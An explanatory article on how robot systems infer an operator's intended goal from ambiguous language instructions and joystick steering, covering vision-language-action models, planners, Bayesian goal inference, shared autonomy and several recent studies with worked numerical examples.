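# How Robots Infer What an Operator Means When Instructions Are Ambiguous

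## What an ambiguous instruction is and how a robot model receives it

People increasingly direct robots in ordinary language. An operator (the person who instructs, steers or supervises the robot) speaks or types a request such as "put the cup away", and a learned model turns the request and the robot's camera images into movement. The request rarely contains everything the robot needs. The operator may not say which cup they mean, assume that the robot's camera shows what they see, or name an object that someone has already moved. The operator's intent is the outcome they want, and the request is sometimes poor evidence of it.

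An instruction is ambiguous when it fits more than one materially different action in the present scene. If two identical clean cups stand on the shelf and the operator only wants a drink of water, there is no ambiguity to resolve because either cup will do.

### From demonstrations to movement

A policy is the learned function that maps what the robot senses, and usually an instruction, to its next movements. Most recent policies that follow language are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, and training it to produce robot movements instead. Google coined the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023 for a model named RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how RT-2 works. In one test, researchers set a Coca-Cola can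 beside framed photographs of celebrities. RT-2 received a camera image and a text prompt asking what action the robot should take to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It returned a string of numbers, with three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, and the model then received the same prompt with a new image. This cycle repeated dozens of times for a single task.

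The model's knowledge of Taylor Swift came from the web text and images Google used to train the underlying VLM, not from the robot data. It learned its movements from workers who, Lee writes, teleoperated (directly steered) 13 robots over 17 months through more than 130,000 small kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object.

Training on such recordings is imitation. Each moment of a recording supplies an image oₜ, the instruction ℓ that goes with the task, and the action aₜ that the person took. The training procedure adjusts the policy π so that the person's action becomes more probable, which amounts to minimising

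L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

over all the recordings. For a model that writes its actions as numbers, this is the same objective that trains a language model to predict the next word.

That formula does not include the intent. Suppose a recording labelled "pick up the cup" shows a table with two cups. The person took one of them, and training pushes the policy towards that cup, with nothing to indicate that the other fitted the words equally well. None of the recorded actions is a question either, so a policy trained only in this way returns a movement for every pairing of image and text, however unclear the text, unless its designers add another kind of output.

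Later VLAs differ from RT-2 in their details. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that they typically take in readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions and the opening of the gripper, as well as images and the instruction. Some divide each movement into numbered steps, as RT-2 did, and others output continuous values. Many produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements from one call of the model. This saves time, but a correction spoken during a chunk cannot affect the policy's output until the next call.

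Continuous policies often use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. Xu and colleagues note that such models can represent complicated distributions of movements, which matters when an instruction could refer to either of two cups. A policy that could output only the average of its demonstrations might reach between the cups. A diffusion policy can give high probability to a reach for each cup and then sample one. The reach looks decisive whichever cup is chosen, and an onlooker cannot tell that the other was almost as likely.

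### The planner above the policy

Many systems use a VLM to plan for the policy. Google did this before RT-2 with PaLM-E, a VLM announced in March 2023 that wrote short English commands, such as "move the blue block to the left", for a smaller model that moved the robot. RT-2 combined the two roles in one model, but builders of systems for longer tasks have since separated them again.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, is a current example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), also called Gemini Robotics 2, and a vision-language model (VLM) that acts as a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"). The VLA converts images and language into motor control. When asked to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks a humanoid robot to a table,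 picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and sets it down. The planner talks with people, observes the room, plans the steps of a longer task, directs the VLA through them and tracks progress, over several minutes and hundreds of decisions.

The two models have different outputs. The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output. The planner can therefore write either a question, such as "Which cup?", or a command for the VLA.

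The planner's output can also conceal an ambiguity in the operator's instruction. If the operator says "put the cup away" and the planner passes on "pick up the red cup", the VLA receives a clear instruction. It may carry out that instruction correctly and still move the wrong cup. Detecting the ambiguity in the original request then depends on the planner.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, treats handling ambiguous instructions as part of the planner's job. The planner decides whether to act, gather information, ask for clarification, continue, retry, replan or stop, and asking or observing again is a valid decision whenever the intent or the evidence is insufficient. The paper also allows for intent that the operator never voices, such as a known preference about where a cup belongs. The planner need not be a robot model. Within weeks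 of the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, systems built around such models matched or beat policies trained for the task on many robot benchmarks. A general-purpose model brings broad knowledge of how people talk, but it also has to handle people changing their minds. In one of the paper's examples, the user calls out "Not the red cup, the blue one" while the robot is already grasping the red cup. The software must then confirm that the arm has stopped and is holding a suitable position before it sends any new command.

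Google DeepMind has published a little about unclear instructions, all of it about the planner. With the July release it introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada writes that the benchmark measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict if a task is possible and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain. That description does not separate doubt about what the operator means from doubt about what the robot can physically do, and a planner could handle one kind of doubt well and the other poorly. The model card contains no scores for this ability and refers readers to a separate safety report. It tells users not to use the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

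The newer VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes the bodies and hands it can control and does not mention unclear requests. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. The ER planner tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but the company did not disclose the number of attempts. The production order settles which bracket goes where, so the trial hardly tests how the robot handles a vague instruction.

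The same release included another safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, of several hundred prompts that disguise a harmful request as a normal one. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 resisted 82%. These scores don't measure how well the models understand operators who want something harmless but state it badly.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Under the strict test in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an instruction is unambiguous only if it picks out one object, or one fixed set of objects, and its verb has no conflicting readings in the scene. The paper opens with the example of a surgeon who says "Pass me the vial" when the tray holds one vial of harmless herbal extract and another with a lethal dose of anaesthetic. The sentence is correct English, and it would be clear if the tray held only one vial.

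The simplest kind of ambiguity occurs when several objects fit the noun, for example if the operator says "the cup" and there are three cups. Counting the objects is not enough to detect ambiguity, because a qualifier may single one out. "The chair by the window" is clear in a room full of chairs if only one stands by the window.

A description can also depend on a standard that the operator has not given. "The large chair" may fit two chairs if both are large beside a third, while "the largest chair" would normally be clear. "The nice book" is a matter of taste.

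The meaning of words such as "left" depends on where the speaker stands. If an operator and a robot face each other across a table with a mug on each side of a plate, "the mug to the left of the plate" refers to exactly one mug from the operator's viewpoint and to the other mug from the robot's.

Sometimes an instruction identifies the object but leaves the goal unclear. Ding and colleagues give the example "deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. A remark like "there's coffee all over the table" names no action, though most people would hear it as a request.

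Finally, an instruction may rest on a false premise, meaning that it assumes something untrue about the scene. "Bring me the milk from the fridge" does this if the milk is already on the counter. This differs from ambiguity because no available action fits the words, whereas several fit an ambiguous instruction. CLARA, an earlier system for sorting commands, therefore separates "infeasible" commands from "ambiguous" and "clear" ones. The robot's problem is similar for false premises and ambiguity, since it has to infer from the words what the operator wanted. This is easy with the milk, but not when the operator asks for the red mug and the only mugs are blue and green.

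The available datasets aren't a reliable guide to how often these problems occur in everyday speech. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark of 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes, of which 11,601 are ambiguous. Of the ambiguous instructions, 46% could refer to several matching objects, 20% have unclear actions, 19% use vague properties and 15% are unclear about viewpoint. But a language model wrote many of the instructions from templates designed to cover each kind of ambiguity, so the proportions partly reflect the design. The team also kept an instruction only if three annotators agreed on whether it was ambiguous, which makes the labels reliable but removes the borderline cases on which people disagree.

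### What the robot can find out by looking

The kinds above sort instructions by what is wrong with the words. A robot deciding what to do next benefits at least as much from knowing where the missing information is. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes information that is in the scene but not yet in the robot's view from information that only the operator has. In the first case, a label may face away from the camera, print may be too small to read from where the robot stands, or the object may be out of sight. The robot can fix any of these problems by moving the camera, but not by reasoning more about the image it already has, because the evidence is not in that image.

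Their example of the other case is medicine. Once the robot has read every package on the table, it knows which medicines are there, but it still cannot tell which one a person wants if they have not mentioned their reason. More pictures will not help. Having read the packages, the robot can ask a better question, offering the medicines by name instead of asking about "the colourful box on the right".

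A single request can lack both information that a camera can supply and information that it can't. When an operator says "left," the camera may show where the operator is standing, but it can't record which viewpoint the operator had in mind.

### Belief over goals

A robot that has to choose between acting, looking and asking needs to represent how unsure it is. It usually does this with a belief over goals, which is a list of the things the operator might want, with a probability for each, adding up to one. The robot updates these probabilities as it gets new evidence.

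The prior is the probability of a goal before the new evidence arrives. It may come from habit (this operator usually wants the blue mug) or from common sense about what people do in kitchens. The likelihood is the probability that this evidence would turn up if the operator did have that goal. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them. For a goal g and evidence e,

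P(g | e) = P(e | g) · P(g) / Σ P(e | g′) · P(g′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every goal g′ on the list and makes the results add up to one. In words, multiply each goal's prior by its likelihood, then rescale. The posterior can serve as the prior for whatever comes next, so that a sentence, a glance and a movement of the hand can each shift the same belief in turn.

The likelihood is the probability that an operator with a given goal would say these words, which people easily confuse with the probability of the goal given the words. If an operator would be equally likely to say "the cup" whichever of two cups they wanted, the phrase doesn't change the relative probability of those cups. It is often slightly more informative than that, because people who know there are two cups tend to say which one they mean, so "the cup" alone suggests that the operator has noticed only one.

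The rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the true goal is missing, as it may well be when the instruction has a false premise, the wrong goals receive all the probability and one of them can look certain. An extra entry for "something else" guards against this, but someone has to choose its starting probability.

A VLA's probabilities, written π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) in the training formula, are over movements rather than goals. Two goals may begin with the same movement, as when both cups lie in the same direction. The policy can then assign almost all its probability to that movement while the operator's goal is still unclear. One goal may also allow many different movements, as when the robot can grasp a cup by the rim or by the handle, so the policy can spread its probability across a dozen grasps of the correct cup.

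### An invented example: two jugs

In a hypothetical case, a robot works in a kitchen where two jugs of the same shape stand beside the sink. One holds yesterday's coffee and the other holds fresh stock for soup. From the robot's starting position, its camera shows both jugs but not what is in them. The operator says "empty the jug", meaning that the robot should pour the contents of one jug down the sink.

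The list has two goals, emptying the coffee jug and emptying the stock jug, and the instruction fits both. The robot could move its camera above the jugs to find out which is which. People throw away old coffee more often than fresh stock, so this would shift the robot's belief towards the coffee. But the operator may still mean the stock, perhaps because they tasted it and found it far too salty, which the camera would not show.

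*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes four checks after each action: whether the system accepted the command, whether execution finished, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result satisfies the user's intent. A robot that pours out a jug of stock instead of the old coffee passes the first three. The fourth reveals the mistake only after the stock is lost, whereas leaving the old coffee for another minute would barely inconvenience the operator.

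## Inferring the operator's goal from movement

Operators steer many robots directly, such as when a person uses a joystick to control an arm on their wheelchair. The steering is evidence of what the person wants, and it often indicates the goal well before the arm gets there. If the operator of the kitchen robot starts moving the gripper with a joystick, the robot can compare that movement with what it would expect from someone who wanted the coffee jug and from someone who wanted the stock jug. Once it has a likely goal, it can help with the rest of the movement. In this approach, called shared autonomy, the operator's input and the robot's policy jointly determine the movement.

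### How a partial path becomes evidence

In the usual model, people tend to take low-cost paths but don't always find the best one. The cost may be distance, time, effort or anything else the operator wants to minimise, and each goal has its own cost function. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* bases the prediction of intent on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would explain someone's behaviour.

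Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, write the model as

P(ξ | g) = exp(−β · C(ξ, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(ξ′, g))

where ξ is a complete path, C(ξ, g) is its cost to someone with goal g, and the sum runs over every possible path ξ′. The number β sets how closely the robot expects people to keep to cheap paths. At β = 0 every path is equally likely. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the cheapest.

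The robot needs an answer before the path is complete. The probability of a partial path is the total probability of all the complete paths that begin with it, and an arm with seven joints has far too many of those to add up. Zurek and colleagues therefore approximate each sum from its cheapest path. Leaving out a correction for how steeply the cost rises around that path, the result is

P(path so far | g) ∝ exp(−β · [cost so far + best remaining cost to g − best cost from the start to g])

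The bracket measures the detour, which is the lowest possible cost of the operator's whole journey to g, given the path so far, minus the cost of the ideal path from the start. The detour is zero if the operator has stayed on the ideal path.

Suppose both jugs start 10 units from the gripper, cost is distance travelled and β is 1. The operator moves the gripper 3 units, which leaves the coffee jug 7.2 units away and the stock jug 9.0. The detour is 3 + 7.2 − 10 = 0.2 if the operator wants the coffee and 3 + 9.0 − 10 = 2.0 if they want the stock, so the likelihoods are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 and exp(−2.0) ≈ 0.135. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the coffee jug a probability of 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.135) ≈ 0.86 and the stock jug 0.14, although the operator has covered less than a third of the distance.

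Subtracting the lowest cost of reaching each object from the start keeps an object from scoring higher just because it started closer. If the coffee jug had started 6 units away and the stock jug 10, a movement of 3 units might leave them 5 and 7.1 units away. A rule that chose the nearest object would still choose the coffee jug. But the detour is 2.0 units for the coffee jug (3 + 5 − 6) and 0.1 for the stock jug (3 + 7.1 − 10), so the formula gives the stock jug a probability of 0.87.

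These figures also depend on β. For the same movement, the coffee jug's probability falls from 0.86 to 0.71 if β is 0.5 and rises to 0.97 if β is 2. Halving the unit of length has the same effect as doubling β, because it doubles every cost. According to Zurek and colleagues, earlier systems of this kind typically set β to 1.

Bayesian inference from movement is still in use. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a system that uses the arm's motion and the operator's gaze to update the probabilities of possible goals during teleoperation.

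### When the true goal is missing from the list

Suppose the operator notices a pan of milk boiling over and steers towards the stove, but the robot's list of possible goals contains only the two jugs. After 3 units of movement, the coffee jug is 9.4 units away and the stock jug 11.6, so the detours are 2.4 and 4.6. Neither jug explains the movement, but Bayes' rule only compares the two, and it gives the coffee jug a probability of 0.90, higher than when the operator really was heading there.

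| Operator's movement | Likelihood, coffee | Likelihood, stock | Belief (coffee / stock) | Belief with a third entry (coffee / stock / something else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the coffee jug | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.68 / 0.11 / 0.21 |
| Towards the milk pan | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.03 / 0.71 |

The last column adds a "something else" entry with the same prior as each jug and a fixed likelihood of 0.25. This entry is the most probable when the movement's likelihood is below 0.25 for both jugs. The value 0.25 is arbitrary, though, and choosing 0.01 would give almost no protection against picking a jug when the operator wants something else.

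Zurek and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated arm that had two goals on its list. They moved the arm along the best path to a third location, and the robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. Their remedy is to estimate β separately for each goal instead of fixing it:

β̂ = t · k / (2 · detour)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the operator can move. A high β̂ means the goal explains the movement well. If β̂ is low for every goal on the list, the list probably lacks the right one, and the robot leaves the operator in control. If the 3 units of movement are three steps in two dimensions, β̂ for the coffee jug is 15 when the operator heads for it and 1.25 when the operator heads for the milk. The ordinary belief is nearly the same in both cases.

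In one study, 11 people steered the simulated arm from a keyboard. On tasks missing from the robot's list, they pressed fewer keys and the arm strayed less from the intended path with this check than when the robot always helped towards its best guess. One of the tasks was pouring, which the method can handle because it represents a goal as a cost function, which need not refer to a place. After five demonstrations of each missing task, the robot learned a cost function for it and added it to the list.

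People add new goals to their own lists of possible goals without demonstrations. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes experiments by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which observers saw a motion head straight for a place they might not have considered. The observers then hypothesised a new goal there, giving the directness of the motion more weight than their earlier beliefs about which goals were possible.

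### Operators who steer badly

Zurek and colleagues concede that a very erratic operator aiming for a listed goal could also produce a low β̂ and so look like someone with a new goal. If the robot keeps β fixed instead of estimating it, it may treat an accidental swerve as deliberate.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched systematically for failures like this in a widely used shared-autonomy program that infers which bottle on a table an operator wants. A simulated operator steered towards one bottle through five waypoints, each of which the search could shift sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The search grouped scenarios by the distance between the bottles and the amount of steering error, kept the slowest scenario found in each group, and made small changes to those to find even slower ones.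 Each run tried 10,000 scenarios. The robot did well when the bottles were far apart and the steering was nearly perfect. When the bottles were close together and the steering was poor, it could settle on the wrong bottle and stay there until the 10-second limit.

Sometimes the controls force an operator to take a detour. Suppose a joystick moves the gripper along only one axis at a time, and the coffee jug is 6 units to the right and 8 units ahead, which is 10 units in a straight line. An operator who goes right first has travelled 6 units and has 8 left, so the formula gives a detour of 4 and a likelihood of only 0.018, even though that joystick allows no shorter route. If the robot measures distance along the axes instead, the shortest route from the start is 14 units and the detour disappears.

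*I Know What You Meant* (2020) uses the term "choice set" for the movements a particular person can make. Much work on learning from demonstrations assumes that this set contains everything the robot can physically do. The paper proves that when a robot has to guess the choice set, assuming too few options gives better worst-case learning than assuming too many. A robot that overestimates the set treats every movement the person didn't make as one they rejected.

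### When two goals share a path

Suppose the coffee jug is 10 units from the gripper and the stock jug is directly behind it, 14 units from the gripper. After the gripper moves 3 units straight ahead, the jugs are 7 and 11 units away. The detour is zero for both jugs, so with equal priors the belief stays at 0.5 each until the gripper either stops at the coffee jug or goes around it. No choice of β changes this, so a robot that must decide earlier needs other evidence.

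Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a program that settled on the wrong goal even when the simulated operator steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood closely behind another and the operator wanted the one at the back, the robot stopped at the front bottle. They traced this to the program's cost function, which dropped when the gripper came within a set distance of an object, so passing close to the front bottle made it look like the goal. The simulated operator also pushed more gently as the gripper neared a waypoint, and the robot's pull towards the front bottle cancelled that push. Removing the drop in cost let the robot reach the correct bottle. Pushing the joystick as hard as possible would also work, but the operator would then be working against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick.

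They also suggest allowing for some probability that the operator changes goals partway through. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports that an early Bayesian model of human observers by Baker and colleagues did not match people's judgements about goals, but later versions that allowed for subgoals and changes of goal did. For example, reaching the coffee jug might be a subgoal if the operator has to move it out of the way to reach the stock.

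### Finding the candidate goals with a camera

All the methods described so far need someone to give the robot a list of goals and their locations. This is impractical in a home, where people bring in new objects and move old ones. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, replaced the list with a camera on the robot's wrist. Their system, VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), measures the depth of each point in view and removes the table and background. An off-the-shelf object detector then counts the objects, a clustering algorithm divides the remaining points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. VOSA uses only the count, so it doesn't matter if the detector mislabels an object.

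For each possible goal g, VOSA computes a score

c(g) = 0.3 · (agreement between the operator's command and a step towards g) + 0.7 · exp(−distance to g)

and takes the goal with the highest score. Belsare and colleagues chose the weights in a small pilot study. The score uses only the current command and position, so VOSA forgets the path that brought the gripper there. It also favours nearby objects, which the path formula avoids by subtracting the best cost from the start. In exchange it is simple enough to recompute continually as objects come and go.

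Eighteen people tried VOSA on a real robot arm, along with plain teleoperation and a version of the same software that used a fixed list of object positions. On a pick-and-place task for which the list was correct, VOSA was faster than teleoperation and came within about 10% of the fixed-list version's time. In another task, participants had to reach between two objects to grasp a third behind them, and the researchers deliberately left the third object off the fixed list. With the fixed-list version, the robot kept pulling towards the front objects, and participants did worse than with no assistance. One of them described the robot as "stuck in an infinite loop". VOSA could detect the third object and required significantly less time and effort than the fixed-list version. Participants rated their confidence that the robot recognised the objective at an average of 5.05 out of 7 with VOSA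 and 2.05 with the fixed list.

The researchers designed that task to defeat the fixed list, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary use. The third task is more informative. Another person set down bottles while the participant used the robot to shelve them, so the fixed list's positions went out of date. VOSA needed only 1.7% less time and 7.7% less input, and neither difference was statistically significant. In all three tasks, VOSA received the correct locations for putting objects down, so it had to work out only which object the participant wanted to pick up.

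In the kitchen, VOSA would find both jugs and could infer from the steering which one the operator was reaching for. But it could not represent the difference between emptying the jug and moving it to the table.

### Candidates that include what to do

Casper, a system from the University of Texas at Austin and two other universities, also infers what the operator wants to do with an object. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the laptop is nearer, the operator probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot, because that is what people usually do with pasta. In Bayes' rule, this knowledge would go into the prior, which the worked examples above set equal for every goal. Casper gets equivalent knowledge from a VLM, GPT-4o, without calculating any probabilities.

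While the operator steers, the VLM examines the scene in one call and lists plausible tasks, such as "pick up the apple" or "navigate to the brown door". Each task combines an object or place with one of eight skills: picking up, placing, pouring, pressing a button, pushing a door open, opening a door with a key card, and two kinds of navigation. In another call, the VLM receives a series of images taken as the operator steers, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its recent motion, and chooses a task from the list.

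Casper infers the operator's intended task several times in parallel and names a task aloud only if enough of the answers agree on it. The operator then presses a key to accept or reject it. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the task by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested how much steering Casper needs to infer the operator's goal. Accuracy rose with the length of the recording until about 100 time steps, then levelled off. In one example, the operator was placing a toy, and after 40 steps the gripper could still have been heading for either a basket or a bag. Casper's answers differed, so it made no suggestion. By 100 steps, it had identified the right container. Across all recording lengths, checking whether the answers agreed reduced the share of wrong predictions.

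Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers come from the same model given the same images. If the operator carries the fresh stock to the sink to pour it away because it is too salty, every call may wrongly infer that the operator wants to set the jug down on the counter, since nobody would pour away good stock. Liu and colleagues propose conformal prediction as a better check for future work. It uses labelled examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

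Thirteen people used Casper on a wheeled robot with two arms for tasks of two to five steps, such as taking a particular jar from a shelf, driving to a table and pouring the contents into a chosen container. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, compared with 76.4% when they steered the robot throughout. The average time fell from 256 to 218.5 seconds. Some of this gain comes from the automated skills rather than from inferring the goal, since pouring by joystick is hard.

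The study also tested two older ways of inferring the target. One chose the object closest to the gripper, and the other used Bayesian updating based on the gripper's distance to each object over time. Both used Casper's automated skills and its choice of which skill to use, so they only had to identify the object. They succeeded in 40.3% and 45.0% of attempts, far below plain teleoperation. In an offline test, a Bayesian version that also used the joystick commands and the low-cost-path model performed about as well as the distance-only version. These methods made mistakes such as choosing to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved towards it. The comparison is good evidence that movement alone is not enough to identify the target in a cluttered room. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian inference in general, because a designer could give the pot a higher prior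 than the sweetener.

All 13 participants were able-bodied. Some reported that the robot had correctly inferred their goal but then failed to achieve it, leaving the arm in a position that was harder to steer from.

### The current action and its purpose

Casper's list of skills limits what it can infer. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes that list too. Its Vision-Intention Model, developed at ETH Zurich, watches a teleoperated robot and writes two short free-text descriptions, one of the ongoing action, such as "pick up the apple", and one of the ongoing mission, such as "put the apple on the plate". To continue the task, the robot needs the mission, because an operator who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate, drop it in a basket or hand it to someone. A VLA can take the mission as its instruction.

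Existing robot recordings usually have one instruction for a whole episode, so the researchers first had to build a dataset. VI AMO contains 6,600 recorded episodes from eleven sources, with 13,653 labelled actions and 9,702 labelled missions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, split each episode's instruction into actions and judged which consecutive actions served the same goal. Another model found where each action began and ended in the video. People reviewed about half of the episodes. Nobody asked the operators what they had been trying to do, so the mission labels rely on the original instructions and a model's judgment of which actions naturally belong together.

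The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 5,500 of the episodes. For each prediction, the model receives four images per camera, spread over the action so far, and a list of the actions already completed.

They tested it on 550 other episodes by comparing its descriptions with the labels. The main measure, Sentence-BERT similarity, turns the description and the label into long lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so identical sentences score 1.

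| Model | Similarity, action | Similarity, mission | Correct mission label among the ten closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Intention Model | 0.825 | 0.821 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0.564 | 37.3% |

These are averages over nine points in each action. At the start of an action, before the operator has made any of its movement, the Vision-Intention Model scores 0.776 for both action and mission. When the action is 95% complete, it scores 0.855 and 0.849. Most of the score therefore comes from the scene, the position of the gripper and what the robot has already done. A variant given only the starting images averaged 0.793 for actions and 0.792 for missions, about 0.03 below the full model.

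This is useful if the aim is to take over early. It also makes the model depend heavily on what people usually do in such a scene. Its average score could stay high even if it often misjudged operators who wanted something unusual.

### What a similarity score shows about the goal

A similarity score of 0.82 does not mean that the model identifies the right goal 82% of the time. "Empty the coffee jug" and "empty the stock jug" share most of their words and describe the same kind of task, so a general measure of sentence similarity is likely to rate them as close. But if the operator wants the coffee jug emptied, emptying the stock jug instead would ruin the soup. "Throw out yesterday's coffee" may score lower against "empty the coffee jug", even though the result would be the same.

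An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model whose wording was always slightly off could get the same score as one that was usually perfect but occasionally chose the wrong object.

Fine-tuning teaches a model how the labels are phrased, which raises its score whether or not it gets better at inferring the operator's goal. Jia and colleagues provide some evidence on this by separating test actions according to whether their action and mission labels had appeared in training. When both labels had appeared, the Vision-Intention Model scored 0.902 for the action and 0.903 for the mission. When neither had, as with 35.4% of test actions, it scored 0.726 and 0.717, while the best competing scores were 0.570 and 0.564. The model therefore led by about 0.15 on labels it could not have memorised, though some of that lead could still come from learning the general style of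 phrasing.

The last column of the table comes closer to measuring whether the model inferred the right goal. For each prediction, the researchers ranked all 539 mission labels in the test set by similarity and checked whether the correct one was in the top ten. It was not about a fifth of the time, sometimes because near-duplicates pushed it down the ranking, as could happen with "pick up the pot lid" and "pick up the silver pot lid". But a wrong prediction can also count as correct, since "empty the coffee jug" would probably rank among the ten labels closest to "empty the stock jug". A stricter test would be to list the things an operator could plausibly want in the current scene and count how often the model chose the right one.

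### Five tasks on a real arm

Jia and colleagues also tested the model on a real robot arm, which an operator steered by moving a gloved hand. The five tasks were placing an apple, placing a banana, putting an egg in a tray, sweeping up rubbish and putting several fruits on a plate. The model proposed a mission, the operator approved it if it was right, and a VLA that the researchers had trained on these tasks took over. The apple and banana tasks shared a scene, so the model had to tell them apart by which fruit the operator steered the arm toward.

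Operators spent 39.8% less time steering when the Vision-Intention Model made the predictions than when GPT-5.6 Luna did, and 34.6% less than when GPT-4o did, in five trials of each task per model. These percentages do not measure the time saved compared with steering the arm throughout. In the sweeping task, neither GPT model produced a usable prediction, so the operator had to steer the arm for the whole task.

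Speed probably explains part of the difference. The Vision-Intention Model ran on a laboratory computer and returned an answer in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, while GPT-5.6 Luna took about 2 seconds and GPT-4o more than 3. Many of these movements last only a few seconds, so a correct but slow answer can arrive after the operator has finished the part the robot could have taken over.

Less steering did not always make the job faster either, because the VLA moved more slowly than a skilled operator. The Vision-Intention Model also lacks reliable confidence estimates. In these trials, operators had to approve a prediction before the robot acted on it, which kept wrong predictions from causing movements. The time saved does not measure how often operators had to reject a prediction.

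## Combining the operator's words with the observed situation

Operators who steer a robot often also talk to it. The words and the steering usually suggest the same goal, and each supplies details the other lacks. When they conflict, the robot needs a way to decide between them.

In the kitchen, the operator has moved the gripper 3 units, and the robot's belief is now 0.86 for emptying the coffee jug and 0.14 for emptying the stock jug. The operator then says "the left one". The operator and the robot face the sink from the same side, and the stock jug is on the left.

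A robot can treat the phrase and the movement as two pieces of evidence about the same goal and work out which is stronger. If it instead executed the instruction literally, it would empty the stock, and if it let context override the words, it would treat the phrase as a slip and empty the coffee.

### Weighing a phrase against a belief

Assume that an operator who wants the stock emptied says "the left one" with probability 0.6, since they might equally have said "the stock" or just pointed. An operator who wants the coffee emptied says it by mistake with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule then gives

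P(stock | "the left one") = (0.14 × 0.6) / (0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

If the probability of the mistake is 0.10 instead, the belief in the stock is 0.49, and the two goals are about even.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Before the operator spoke, coffee was 6.1 times as probable as stock. In the first calculation, the phrase is 30 times as likely from someone who wants the stock as from someone who wants coffee, so stock becomes much more probable. In the second, it is only 6 times as likely, so coffee remains slightly more probable.

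Executing the words literally in effect sets the probability of a mistake to zero. The robot's probability that the operator wants the stock would then jump to 1, even if it had been 99.9% sure they wanted the coffee. Letting context override the words in effect assumes that the operator is equally likely to use the phrase whichever jug they want, so the phrase carries no information.

The rule is simpler when stated in terms of e, the fraction of instructions naming a side that name the wrong one. If e is the same for both jugs, and people mention sides equally often for both, the ratio of the likelihoods is (1 − e)/e. With two possible goals, the goal the operator names becomes the more probable one whenever e is lower than the probability that the context alone gave it, which here is 0.14. The mistake probability of 0.02 corresponds to an operator who, when naming a side, names the wrong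 one about 3% of the time, and 0.10 corresponds to one time in seven.

Multiplying the evidence this way assumes that the movement and the phrase are independent once the goal is fixed. An operator who wrongly believes the left jug holds the coffee would steer left and say "left". The robot would count one false belief as two pieces of evidence and become almost certain of the wrong jug.

### What else the speaker could have said

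The probability of 0.6 depends on which other phrases the operator could have used. A literal listener checks which objects fit the words, while a pragmatic listener considers which goal would lead a cooperative speaker to choose those words in this situation.

For example, one of two jugs might have a lid. The phrase "the jug" fits both, so a literal listener has no preference. But a speaker who wanted the jug with the lid could easily have mentioned the lid. If speakers say just "the jug" 30% of the time when they want the one with the lid and 80% of the time when they want the plain one, then, given equal priors, the probability that the speaker wants the plain jug is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

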